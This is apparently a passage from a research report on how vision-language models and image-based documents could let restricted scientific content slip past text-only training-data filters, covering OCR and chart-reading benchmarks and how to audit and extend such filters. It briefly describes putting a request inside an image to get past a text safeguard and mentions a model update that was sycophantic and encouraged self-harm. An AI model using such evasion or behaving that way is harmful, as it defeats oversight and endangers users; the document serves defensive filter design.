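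Putting a request in a picture to get past a guard doesn't depend on open weights, but it matters to an open developer who also runs a public service, and to other companies that host the developer's model. An image check would protect only those services, because someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the guard and doesn't need the picture.

Operators of hosted services can respond in more ways than the developer of a downloaded model. Casper and colleagues list identity checks on customers, monitoring for misuse, and patching or withdrawing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluations found that an update was sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

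### Public, paywalled and withheld material

How much these routes could reveal depends on who can already access the page. Public material includes open-access papers, patents and anything else people can read without special permission. A filter can keep it out of a model, but the source remains public. A model trained on this material might still save people the search, or expose them to something they would not have known to look for.

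A vision-language model cannot get through a paywall, so in the transcription and upload routes the user must already have a copy of the paywalled material. But in the training route, if a developer trained a model on copies of subscription papers and the model learned from their figures, it could pass some of that content on to people who never had access.

Withheld material has never been published. Li, Pan and colleagues, for example, removed 122 biology questions from their benchmark because the questions contained sensitive information. Nobody can recover them by scanning the published version. Likewise, a better page reader won't restore a step that scientists left out of a paper and its figures. If a withheld document leaks, people with a copy can transcribe it, but they got access through the leak.

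A model might be able to work out an unpublished detail by reasoning from published ones rather than by reading it. Casper and colleagues list as unresolved the related question of whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter correctly approved. Checking images more thoroughly would not settle that question.

### Compared with a person reading the page

The main objection to these concerns is that people can already read public figures without a model. This seems right for a single page in a familiar language. Anyone with a ruler can read the rising times off the bread chart. An expert can also tell whether the times are plausible, so a transcript saves the expert a few minutes at most.

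The objection is weaker when there are many pages. A person who spent 15 minutes on each of the 24,453 biology papers behind WMDP would need more than 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, to read them all. Software can process pages in parallel and finish much sooner. This speed makes little difference to someone who needs the answer to one question. It benefits only those who need a large collection, such as a skilled group that plans to fine-tune a model. A group with that much expertise and computing power could probably pay for commercial character recognition anyway, but an open model would save it money and let it work without an outside company that might notice what it was transcribing.

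A vision-language model may be able to transcribe and translate a scanned page in one step, which could help both novices and experts. Someone who can't read the page's language gets little from its prose, and a scan has no characters to paste into a translation program. An expert is more likely than a novice to notice a mistranslated term or unit. Translation matters less for charts and tables, which depend mainly on numbers.

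Software can find, read and use documents without a person looking at each one. In the transcription route, this automation mostly helps people who can already build such a system and check its results. A novice could run the software but would struggle to tell whether it had collected the right documents or read them correctly.

The training route also makes automation useful to novices. The developer's system reads the images once, and everyone who later uses the model may benefit, including people who have never heard of the source. Without the model, they could read a public figure only if they knew it existed and where to look. The fact that a person could read the same figure is therefore least reassuring for this route, provided that the model learns from the images, which is the step with the weakest evidence.

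In the upload route, how much the model helps depends on what the user asks for. The user already has the page, so reading out the numbers adds almost nothing. Explaining what the numbers mean, or how one step leads to the next, could help a novice considerably and an expert slightly. The image adds risk only if a text-only filter would block the same help when the user types out the passage.

| Route | Necessary conditions | Added help over reading by eye | Who could intervene |
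|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The filter passes a legible image with restricted content; training gives the model a reason to learn it; the model can recall it later | Potentially large for people who don't know the source exists, but unmeasured | Dataset builders and the model's developer, before release |
| Transcription | Someone has the right documents and can judge them; the transcripts are accurate enough; a second model can use them | Small for a few pages; larger for skilled groups with many scans, or for readers who don't know the language | Publishers and archives that control access; the second model's developer, through safeguards in the weights; its host, if it has one |
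| Upload | The user has the page; the model can read it; neither refusal training nor a check on the image or answer stops the reply | Explanation and translation, mainly for novices | The operator of the hosted service, at any time |

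## How accurately open models read pages, tables and charts

The transcription and upload routes work only if a model reads the page correctly. On difficult PDFs, the best open models pass more than 80% of a standard set of checks, and they do about as well on tables. They are much less reliable on old scans, charts without printed values and scientific figures that require interpretation. All these tests use ordinary documents, such as academic papers, invoices and World Bank statistics.

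### Pages

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) maintains olmOCR-Bench, a benchmark of about 7,000 pass-or-fail checks on 1,400 PDFs. Poznanski and colleagues verified the checks by hand and chose documents that are often hard to transcribe, such as multi-column pages, dense small print, tables and old scans. Some checks test whether the model's transcript includes a certain phrase or leaves out a page number. Others test whether passages are in the right order, whether table cells are correctly placed relative to each other, whether a formula looks right when rendered, and whether the transcript is free of endless repetition. A model's overall score is the average of its pass rates across the document categories.

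*Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, October 2025) reported a score of 82.4 for olmOCR 2, Ai2's open-weight model with seven billion parameters. Two closed systems scored much lower, with Mistral's paid transcription service at 72.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 68.9. Two other open-weight models were already at about the same level as olmOCR 2, with their developers reporting 83.1 for Chandra and 82.5 for Infinity-Parser. The margin of error is about one point, so these scores don't show which of the three is most accurate.

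LightOnOCR-2, an open-weight model with one billion parameters, has since overtaken olmOCR 2. Its developer, LightOn, reports an average score of 83.2, excluding the category for headers and footers. olmOCR 2 scores 96.1 in that category, and its average falls to about 80.5 without it, nearly three points below LightOnOCR-2. LightOn also reports that its model is 1.7 times as fast.

Open models are still weakest on old scans. olmOCR 2 passed only 47.7% of the checks on these, and the best result Poznanski and colleagues list is Chandra's 50.4%. Yet olmOCR 2 passed 82.3% on old scans of mathematical pages, which suggests that the difficulty comes from faded print and handwriting rather than scanning itself. An open model will probably read a recent, clean scan far better than an archival letter.

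*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) measured the effect of image quality. Its benchmark, PureDocBench, has 1,475 pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a real capture, such as a phone photo of a printout or a compressed screenshot. The pages were generated from scratch, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. Each score averages the results for text, formulas and tables. Across 58 models, scores fell by an average of 3.3 points on the degraded pages and 11.6 points on the real captures. The results don't mark which models have open weights, but olmOCR 2 is an open-weight model, and its score fell from 69.4 on clean pages to 56.1 on real captures.

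OvisOCR3, which Alibaba released in October 2026, is the newest of these open models and, at 0.8 billion parameters, one of the smallest. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) claims the highest PureDocBench score among the models it compares, and a score of 96.74 on the OmniDocBench benchmark. Both are the developer's own results, and the OmniDocBench score is high partly because the pages are easier. In the original PureDocBench comparison, only seven of the 58 models averaged more than 75.

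### What a million pages cost

Ai2's announcement, *olmOCR 2*, says that transcribing 10,000 pages costs less than $2, or under $200 per million pages. Poznanski and colleagues give $165 per 10,000 pages, but their figure almost certainly refers to a million pages. They say that one high-end chip produces about 3,500 tokens per second. If the chip costs $3 an hour (an assumption), $165 pays for 55 hours, or 693 million tokens. That would be about 69,000 tokens per page for 10,000 pages, far more than a page holds, but a plausible 690 per page for a million pages.

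The comparison with closed models does not depend on which unit is right. In the same table, GPT-4.1 costs 37 times as much as olmOCR 2 and scores 71.0 on the checks, while olmOCR 2 scores 82.3.

Transcribing documents therefore costs very little compared with the expert work of finding and judging them. If each of the 24,453 biology papers behind the WMDP benchmark were ten pages long, transcribing them all at $165 per million pages would cost about $40.

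Developers already transcribe documents on a much larger scale. Ai2 ran olmOCR on more than 100 million PDFs to make training data for its open language model, Olmo 3, and obtained roughly a trillion tokens. At 3,500 tokens per second, a single chip would take about nine years to produce that many, but the software can divide the work among hundreds of machines.

### Tables

A transcript of a table can contain a wrong value, or it can put a correct value in the wrong place. Many benchmarks measure both with tree-edit similarity, known as TEDS. This method treats the table as a tree that branches into rows, which branch into cells. It then finds the cheapest set of edits that would turn the transcript's tree into the correct one. Adding or removing a row or a cell costs 1. Correcting the text in a cell costs the fraction of its characters that must change. The score is:

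similarity = 1 − (total cost of the edits ÷ number of nodes in the larger tree)

The bread table from earlier has a heading row and four rows of results, each with two cells. A simplified tree of the table has 16 nodes: the table, five rows and ten cells. Three faulty transcripts would score as follows.

| Transcript | Cost of the edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 105 minutes misread as 165, everything else right | 1/3 | 97.9% |
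| All rising times moved up one row, last cell empty | 1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1 = 8/3 | 83.3% |
| Row for 32 °C missing, everything else right | 3 | 81.3% |

All four rising times in the second transcript are wrong, yet it scores higher than the third, which leaves a gap but contains no wrong values. A baker who followed the second would get every batch wrong.

The checks in olmOCR-Bench are stricter about misplaced values. A check that requires 105 to be to the right of 28 fails outright on the first two transcripts. Edit distance, where lower is better, can favor a wrong table over a correct one. In an example from Poznanski and colleagues, a table with a score in the wrong column got 3.70, while a correct copy with different formatting code got 32.08. But their checks don't cover cells that nobody chose to test.

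The table below gives results for tables only. The PureDocBench scores are tree-edit similarities averaged over the three versions of each page. The olmOCR-Bench scores for Chandra and MinerU 2.5 come from their developers.

| Model | Weights | Checks passed, olmOCR-Bench | Similarity, PureDocBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra 0.1 | Open, with restrictions on use | 88.0% | – |
| olmOCR 2 | Open | 84.9% | – |
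| MinerU 2.5 | Open | 84.9% | 73.6% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Unconfirmed; those of its predecessor, MinerU 2.5, are open | – | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Open | – | 74.3% |
| Mistral OCR service | Closed | 60.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | – | 84.7% |

MinerU2.5-Pro has only 1.2 billion parameters, but it scores within about five points of Gemini 3.6 Flash and nearly six points above its predecessor. LightOn says tables are among the categories in which LightOnOCR-2 improved most. The two columns of scores aren't comparable. MinerU 2.5, for example, scores 84.9% in one and 73.6% in the other.

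When a table runs over several pages, a model that transcribes one page at a time may return the second page of numbers without the headings that explain them. OvisOCR3 can detect that a table continues and rebuild it as a single table. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* claims that the model had the best results of those compared on two tests of this ability.

### Charts

Chart scores depend heavily on which charts a benchmark contains and how it counts errors. *PlotPick* (Carstensen, 2026) compared nine general vision-language models with DePlot, an open model from 2023 that only converts charts into tables. On 300 synthetic charts from the ChartX benchmark, the nine models scored between 79.1% and 96.0%, and DePlot scored 74.3%. The top six models are closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three are from Mistral, which releases the weights of some of its models, but Carstensen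 doesn't classify them by whether their weights are open. The results therefore show little about how accurately current open models read charts.

The score combines the share of extracted numbers that match a true value with the share of true values the model found. A number matches if it is within 5% of the true value, so for a true value of 105 minutes, any reading from 99.75 to 110.25 counts as correct. The score does not depend on which label a number belongs to, so a model that read all four rising times correctly but assigned each to the wrong temperature would still score 100%.

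Much of the models' lead over DePlot came from box plots, which summarise a set of measurements by its median, quartiles and extremes. DePlot returned only one number per box and scored 24.8% on this chart type. Across the other five chart types combined, seven of the nine models led DePlot by 4.7 to 11.6 points, and the two weakest had no lead.

Results also differed on PlotQA, a second synthetic benchmark, where Carstensen tested six of the nine models. Two matched or slightly beat DePlot, and the other four scored between 3.8 and 30.3 points lower. DePlot had an advantage because it had trained on charts from the same generator. In an earlier version of the paper, Carstensen claimed that every model beat DePlot on both benchmarks, but withdrew the claim after discovering that the software had compared most PlotQA answers with category labels instead of plotted values. Scores also depend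 on the 5% tolerance. Tightening it to 1% lowered DePlot's score only from 87.0% to 82.8%, but lowered that of GPT-5.4 nano, a small closed model, from 56.7% to 31.7%.

All these charts were synthetic. Carstensen says that accuracy on biomedical figures has not been established and that users must check every extracted value against the figure.

*Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* gives clearer evidence about open models. Its benchmark, WB-ChartExtract, has 1,000 charts made from World Bank data. The charts have no printed values and about seven times as many data points as those in ChartQA, an older benchmark. The scoring compares each value together with its row and column labels, so it penalises a correct number in the wrong place.

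| Model | Weights | ChartQA | WB-ChartExtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | Open | 91.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 75.1 | 30.4 |
| DePlot | Open | 88.3 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 87.7 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 84.8 | 51.3 |

Qwen3-VL had the best ChartQA score of any general model in the study, but scored almost 40 points lower on the denser charts. GPT-5.1, a closed model, did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL on the denser charts, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on both sets of charts. Scores also varied widely by chart type. Llama 4 Scout scored 48.4 on grouped bars, where each value has a visible top edge, but 13.9 on area charts, where filled regions overlap or stack.

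The researchers then tried to reduce errors by asking the same model to read each chart up to 20 times. Their software lines up the rows and columns of the resulting tables and takes the median for each cell. Suppose five readings of the rising time at 28 °C are 105, 104, 140, 106 and 105. The mean is 112, but the median is 105, so the one bad reading has no effect. The method raised Qwen3-VL's score from 52.9 to 56.2 and Llama 4 Scout's from 30.4 to 33.1. The cost of running Qwen3-VL on all 1,000 charts rose from $0.63 to $9.03, which is still low. But the method can't correct a mistake that a model makes every time, and the small gains suggest that many mistakes are of this kind.

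Results on real figures can be much better when the task is narrow. In *Beyond Text and Tables*, Roy, Grisan and colleagues (2026) extracted one property of piezoelectric ceramics, materials that produce a voltage under pressure, from 48 published articles. They counted a value as correct if it was within a small fixed distance of the true value, at most two units. They tested four closed models. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.97 out of 1, and the others scored between 0.71 and 0.84. The software also used the articles' text to work out chemical formulas, so these scores reflect more than chart reading. Still, they show that a system can recover data from published figures quite accurately when its developers know in advance which property they want and which units to expect.

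### Figures that need interpretation

A model can copy tables fairly well and still be poor at answering questions about them. The open model Qwen3-VL-8B copied tables with a similarity of 74.3% on PureDocBench. LAB-Bench, a set of 1,967 questions about biology research, includes sections that test whether a model understands what figures and tables imply, beyond reading values off them. The same model answered 34.0% of the table questions and 24.7% of the figure questions correctly. The two benchmarks use different tables and scales, so one score can't be subtracted from the other.

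This limits the upload route more than the transcription route, because the upload route needs one model to both read and interpret, while the transcription route can use a second model to interpret.

Fine-tuning can improve interpretation at little cost. In *Ryze*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3-VL-8B to biology for under $200. Their system collected about 20,000 open-access papers and extracted the text, tables and figures. A larger model then wrote questions about them, each with the evidence for its answer, which could include a figure, its caption and the paragraphs that discuss it. The team first trained Qwen3-VL-8B to imitate the answers, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They released BioVLM-8B, the resulting model, with open weights.

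| LAB-Bench section | Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | BioVLM-8B (open) | GPT-5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 24.7% | 35.2% | 36.5% |
| Tables | 34.0% | 45.6% | 36.9% |
| Research literature | 38.7% | 65.5% | 45.7% |
| Laboratory protocols | 38.3% | 72.3% | 65.7% |
| All eight sections | 35.4% | 48.0% | 44.2% |

The largest gains were in questions about protocols and the research literature. The score on figure questions rose by about ten points, but the model still got nearly two thirds of them wrong. The choice of training data mattered. Training on the same amount of text from each of two existing sets of medical questions left the model below its starting score, at 26.6% and 29.0%.

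The gains may not carry over fully to other tests. Huang and colleagues didn't train on LAB-Bench questions, but they used its list of skills to decide which questions to generate and the model's scores on it to decide when to stop adding data. They acknowledge that the results show better coverage of the skills in this benchmark rather than general improvement, and they encourage tests on benchmarks that played no part in the training.

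LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, has a new set of figure questions. According to *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)* (2026), a newsletter, a literature-search system called Alexandria answered 62.5% of these correctly and a rival called Edison 58.1%. Alexandria repeatedly zooms in on parts of a figure when the answer depends on a small label or plotted value. The newsletter doesn't say whether the vision-language models behind the two systems have open weights. The questions differ from those in the original benchmark, so these scores can't be compared directly with BioVLM-8B's.

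In *Do you "see" what I "see"?*, Evans, Naiman and colleagues (2026) asked closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more than 33,000 questions about 200 synthetic figures. They left out open models because these generally do worse on questions about charts. Accuracy generally fell as figures gained panels and plotted elements, though the better models remained accurate on some tasks, such as recognising the type of plot. When a histogram had many bars, the models tended to undercount them. Between 30% and 60% of scientific charts have several panels, according to earlier work the paper cites.

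### Errors that an average hides

A misread axis can affect every value on a chart. If a model reads the "200" on the bread chart's axis as "300", it will count each pixel as one minute instead of half a minute. The rising time of 190 minutes becomes 280, and 105 becomes 110. The 110 is within Carstensen's tolerance, so the model would get partial credit for the chart even though it had the scale wrong. Evans and colleagues found more character errors in the labels on vertical axes than in those on horizontal axes, probably because the text is rotated.

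Omissions can also change the meaning of values that the model copied correctly. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* shows a clean page with scores and weights for three categories, one of them labelled "Social". One model left out that label and its 25% weight, but kept all three scores and the neighbouring labels. A reader with only the transcript could easily match a score to the wrong category.

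On the World Bank charts, mislabelled values made up at most 1.4% of the results for the models whose errors the researchers broke down. Wrong values and missing data points were far more common. The share of invented data points varied widely between models. It was less than 1% for Qwen3-VL, about 10% for GPT-5.1 and about 13% for TinyChart, a specialised chart reader.

Models can invent text on ordinary pages as well. The first version of olmOCR made up text when given a blank page, because a bug had kept blank pages out of its training data. Ai2 fixed the bug and retrained the model, but its score on olmOCR-Bench stayed at 78.5, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem or the fix.

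Other mistakes affect only a character or two. Huang and colleagues describe how character recognition turned the gene mutation V600E into "V6OOE", with two letter Os in place of the zeros. Such an error barely changes an average score, but a search for "V600E" would miss the misread name.

Someone who wants only the general trend can tolerate several of these errors, but someone following a procedure may need every quantity to be right. If a model read 96% of values correctly and its errors were independent, it would get ten particular values all right about two times in three (0.96^10 ≈ 0.66). At 79%, it would do so about one time in ten. Real errors cluster because one misread axis spoils many values, so probably more charts are read entirely correctly than this calculation suggests, and the rest contain more errors.

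Disagreement between repeated readings only weakly indicates which values are wrong. On the World Bank charts, the readings varied more when the final table was less accurate, but the correlation was modest, at about −0.37 for the best of three measures. If a model misreads an axis the same way every time, its readings will agree even though they are wrong. Carstensen's software asks the model to rate its own confidence, but nobody has tested whether low ratings identify the wrong values. The software also shows each table beside the original figure so that a person can compare them, but checking every value takes up much of the time that automation saves.

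## Auditing a text-only filter for what it misses

An audit of a training-data filter estimates how many restricted documents got through. A text-only filter passes every document it cannot read, and its log may record an unread scan the same way as a harmless page. An auditor therefore has to look at the pages as a reader would see them, as well as the text the filter received.

Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, analysed 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. With character recognition switched off, 8.1% yielded no text. Some of these may be photographs, drawings or faulty files rather than scanned pages. The two-term blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues would keep all the files without text.

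Consider a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are restricted. Of the restricted documents, 7,000 have the restricted content in text the filter can read, 2,000 are scans without a text layer, and 1,000 have the restricted content only in figures. The developer knows none of these numbers when the audit starts.

### Writing the content policy

The developer first defines what counts as restricted, precisely enough that two people would sort the same document the same way. In the bread example, the policy might cover any document that gives a rising time together with a temperature. The developer also has to specify whether one chart makes a 300-page baking manual restricted, and whether a spreadsheet published alongside a paper counts as part of the paper.

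Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, wrote such a policy to screen biology preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The policy has 17 categories, 12 of them based on official rules for research that could be misused. A paper scores from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (explicit evidence) in each category, and an average of 3 or more in any category flags it. The instructions separate direct evidence, such as a reported result that fits the category, from contextual evidence, where the study's design only implies a fit.

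A language model did the scoring, and its repeated scores agreed least in two of the five categories that Sharma and colleagues had defined themselves. They attribute this partly to ambiguous definitions. Human reviewers would probably have similar trouble, so it makes sense to try a policy on a few dozen documents before the main audit.

### Dividing and sampling the corpus

The next step is to divide the corpus by storage format into four groups: documents with a text layer but no informative pictures, documents with a text layer and charts or other informative pictures, scans, and files that the extraction software could not read properly.

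That last group is easy to overlook because extraction can fail silently. Common Crawl used to store only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of each file, which cut off many PDFs. Foppiano recreated these fragments and ran two common extraction programs on them. PDFium failed to open 96.7% of the fragments, so its failures would show up as errors. PyMuPDF opened 98.9% but got no text from 72.4%, and a pipeline that counts successful parses would record these as successes. The fragments rarely contain pages that a model could read either, so the danger would arise if a developer filtered them, later downloaded the complete files and didn't run the filter again.

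Sorting scans from other PDFs is also error-prone. Hugging Face labelled 1,388 complete PDFs by hand and found that 144 of them, about 10%, needed character recognition. The classifier it trained to find them scored 0.71 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Some scans will therefore end up among the documents with readable text, so the auditor needs to check for them there.

The auditor then draws a random sample from each part. Suppose 80,000 documents in the invented corpus are scans. A sample of 1,000 documents from the whole corpus would include about 80 scans, only about two of them restricted, while a sample of 1,000 scans would include about 25 restricted ones. From those 25, the auditor would estimate that the corpus contains 2,000 restricted scans, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1,300 to 2,900.

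Counting documents can hide how much material got through the filter, because a long report counts the same as a one-page leaflet. In Foppiano's corpus, documents of more than 50 pages made up 5% of the files but held 53.5% of the text. Foppiano recommends reporting statistics by document and by token. Scans have no tokens, but an auditor can count their pages instead. The long documents in Foppiano's corpus held 54.3% of all pages, close to their share of the text.

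### Labelling whole documents

Experts then label each sampled document against the policy, preferably without knowing what the filter decided. They need to see the rendered pages, including every figure, and any supplementary files the developer plans to use. They should also note where they found the restricted content, so that an auditor can tell which documents are restricted only because of a figure. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly recommends that literature systems link each claim to a particular sentence, table cell or figure panel.

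Two experts should label some of the documents independently, to show how far the results depend on who did the labelling. Mohanty, Nandigama and colleagues (2026), in *ElectroChemLLM*, did this for 50 records in a database of electrochemistry results. The reviewers agreed on 95%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

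Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters a lot when restricted documents are rare. If two people each marked 1% of documents as restricted at random, they would agree on about 98% of them (0.99² + 0.01²), but their kappa would be zero. A random set of 50 documents from the invented corpus would most likely contain no restricted ones, so the set for double labelling needs extra documents that someone already suspects are restricted.

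### Recall for each part

The auditor can now compare the labels with the filter's decisions. Suppose the filter catches 95% of the restricted documents in readable text and none of the other restricted documents.

| Where the restricted content is | Restricted documents | Caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text | 7,000 | 6,650 | 95% |
| Scans without a text layer | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Only in figures | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
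| Whole corpus | 10,000 | 6,650 | 66.5% |

A third of the restricted documents got through the filter. Improving the text classifier would help very little, because even a perfect one would raise recall over the whole corpus only to 70% if it still could not read the scans and figures.

### What a clean sample allows

In a real audit, the number of missed documents is the hardest to estimate because they are rare among the documents that passed. Suppose the filter removes 10,000 documents, of which 6,650 are restricted, and passes 990,000, of which 3,350 are restricted.

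If an auditor checks 3,000 passed documents and finds nothing restricted, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance that all 3,000 are harmless is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. That rate would also mean roughly 990 restricted documents among the 990,000 that passed. With 6,650 caught and 990 missed, recall would be 87%. When a sample contains no restricted documents, the 95% upper limit is about three divided by the sample size.

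Lowering the limit from 990 documents to 100 would require a clean sample of almost 30,000. Reviewing that many at ten minutes each would take about 5,000 hours of expert time.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every restricted document in their sample. With 3,350 restricted documents among those that passed, reviewers who examined 3,000 whole documents should find about ten. Reviewers who saw only the extracted text could recognise just the 350 that the filter had missed in readable text. They would find about one on average, and about a third of the time they would find none. In that case, they would report an upper limit of 990 missed documents, when the real number was more than three times as high. A larger sample would not fix this, because the reviewers still could not see the content that was missing from the extracted text.

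### What the surrounding text gives away

The zero for figures in the invented corpus is probably too pessimistic for many real collections. A filter can remove a document without reading the values in its charts if it recognises the subject, which the title, caption and body text often reveal. Yu, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) note in *Are figure legends sufficient?* that biomedical figures are difficult to understand without their associated text. Authors therefore have good reason to explain their figures in words, and those words can trigger a filter.

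A text-only filter can miss information that appears only in a figure. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a caption may leave out relevant observations and that the main text may discuss only part of a figure. For example, a paper on ovens could include a chart of dough rising times and not mention dough anywhere else. If a dataset has separated the figures from their articles, the filter has no surrounding text to check.

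If the filter could identify 400 of the 1,000 figure-only documents from their text, recall over the invented corpus would rise from 66.5% to 70.5%. Identifying all 1,000 would raise it only to 76.5%, because the filter would still receive nothing from the scans. Some scans come with a title or catalogue entry that a filter could read, but an auditor would have to check how often.

### A screening of biology preprints

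Sharma and colleagues applied their policy to bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search based on US policy and an international export-control list kept 2,361, or 4.5%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then scored each of the 1,000 most recent of those three times, with the categories in a different order each time.

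The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints. Of these, 114 met the threshold in a category for "dual-use research of concern", 142 in a category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and 53 in one of the team's own categories. Some papers are counted more than once. If the same share held for all 2,361 preprints, the model would flag about 550, or 1% of the collection. Sharma and colleagues stress that a flag shows only that certain information is available, not that the paper is dangerous or that its authors did anything wrong.

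To check the method, the team scored 500 preprints that the keyword search had excluded and 500 random papers from arXiv, a preprint server used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Across all categories, the excluded preprints averaged 0.020 and the arXiv papers 0.001, compared with 1.162 for the preprints that had passed the keyword search. All these averages differed significantly from random scoring, but this is weak evidence because a model that gave almost every paper a zero would pass the same test.

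The choice of model made a large difference. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the same 1,000 preprints an average of only 0.19. GPT-4.1's own results also varied between runs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement between runs and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the 17 categories. Only eight categories reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. The study had no large-scale check by human experts, so it gives no reliable estimate of the method's precision or recall.

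Like a blocklist, the keyword search also discards papers that use unexpected wording. A control group of 500 can rule out only fairly common misses. Even if none of the 500 had met the threshold for a flag, up to 0.6% of the excluded preprints could have done so, by the rule of three (3/500). That would be about 300 papers, more than the 232 that the model flagged.

Sharma and colleagues examined only titles and abstracts, and left full methods sections, supplements, code and figures to future work. An abstract alone was often enough to flag a paper, which offers some support for relying on surrounding text. But their results can't show how many papers with an unremarkable abstract contain restricted details in a figure. That matters if a developer uses the method to choose what to remove from training data, as they propose.

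### Information found only in figures, tables and supplements

In the invented corpus, 10% of restricted documents are in the figure-only group. Nobody has published the real share for restricted content, but studies of ordinary science give a rough idea of how much information is missing from the text.

The most direct numbers come from Mohanty and colleagues, who used software to build a database from about 15,000 electrochemistry papers. Each record describes an electrolyte, the material that carries ions in a battery or similar cell, and its measured properties. Among the records whose source the software could identify, 2.6% came only from a figure, 5.0% came only from a table, and 58.6% combined text with tables or figures.

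The 2.6% probably understates how many individual values appear only in figures. If the text names the electrolyte and a plot gives its conductivity, the record counts as mixed, even if the conductivity appears nowhere else. The software also tended to miss plotted values. Its descriptions of figures scored 1.8 out of 3 for completeness and 2.4 for accuracy. Mixed records matter less for a filter that judges whole documents, because the text usually contains some of the relevant terms.

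*Toward Reliable Ad-hoc Scientific Information Extraction* (2024) traced the data in two materials science datasets to their sources. In the alloy dataset, the largest share came from tables and a significant share came from figures. A language model that received only text missed all the data in figures, two thirds of that in tables and one third of that in prose. The losses from tables and prose show that a text-only system can miss information even when it has access to the characters.

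Hanspers and colleagues found that text-mining software recognised no genes in the text of 46.5% of papers with diagrams of molecular pathways. Character recognition found at least one human gene in 91% of the diagrams. A text-only filter that relied on gene names could therefore miss many of these papers, although the difference in software may explain part of the gap.

Supplementary files can hold much more than the paper itself. In *Literature mining of genetic variants for curation*, Jimeno Yepes and Verspoor (2014) tested a program that finds genetic mutations in text and had scored 0.92 out of 1 on a standard test that combines precision and recall. They checked how many of the mutations in two expert-curated databases it could find in the papers those databases cited. From the abstracts and whatever full texts they could obtain, it recovered about 2% of the mutations in COSMIC, a database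 on cancer, and just over 8% of those in InSiGHT, a database on inherited bowel cancer.

Recall was low partly because the team had the full text of only about a quarter of the cited articles. But it was also low for the articles in an open-access archive, where the team could search every part of each article.

| Parts searched | COSMIC (563 articles) | InSiGHT (13 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 2% | 8% |
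| Full text and tables | 3% | 15% |
| Supplementary files alone | 50% | 35% |
| Everything, including abstracts | 53% | 46% |

The InSiGHT column is weak evidence because only one of its 13 articles had supplementary files. The COSMIC result depends heavily on a few very large studies, since 4% of the articles in the whole database account for about 80% of the mutations. The share of mutations that appear only in supplements is therefore much higher than the share of articles a filter would misjudge. An article with a thousand mutations in a spreadsheet would normally mention cancer genetics in its abstract.

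Pasche, Mottaz and colleagues later found a similar pattern in *Assessing the use of supplementary materials to improve genomic variant discovery* (2023). They searched for 1,803 genetic variants and found no match for 907 of them in abstracts or full texts. Supplementary files contained a match for 571 of those 907 (63%). In a small manual check, only about two thirds of the documents were correct, so some of the matches were false.

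Supplements are common outside genetics too. According to *FAIR-SMART expands access to supplementary materials for research transparency*, 3,688 of 10,000 randomly chosen biomedical articles had at least one supplementary file. The tables in those files took up 142 times as much storage as the tables in the articles.

Most of this supplementary material is in spreadsheets, Word files and other formats that a text-only filter could read. The filter misses it only if the developer never passes it the files. An audit should therefore treat supplements separately from scans and figures, and first check whether the filter received them.

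## Building a training-data filter that covers images

In the invented corpus, a filter that caught 95% of the restricted documents with readable text still missed a third of all restricted documents, because it got no input from scans or figures. A developer has four main ways to catch more of them: transcribe images and filter the transcripts, classify images directly, remove every figure from flagged documents, or exclude whole sources. These methods fail on different material, so a good filter will probably combine them.

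### Transcribing images for the text filter

This design turns page images and figures into text, then passes the text to the filter the developer already has. When the transcript of the scanned bread page contains "dough" and "yeast", the filter flags it as it would flag the word-processor file. The content policy, blocklist and classifier can stay the same, and a reviewer can read the transcript to see why the filter removed a page.

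Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that already does the transcription half of this. Reflection converts PDFs to text to train Beam, an open-weight language model. CPUs render pages as images while GPUs on the same machine transcribe the pages that are ready. The system stores a document only when it has finished every page, so later steps never receive a partial document. A hazard filter at that point could check the complete text.

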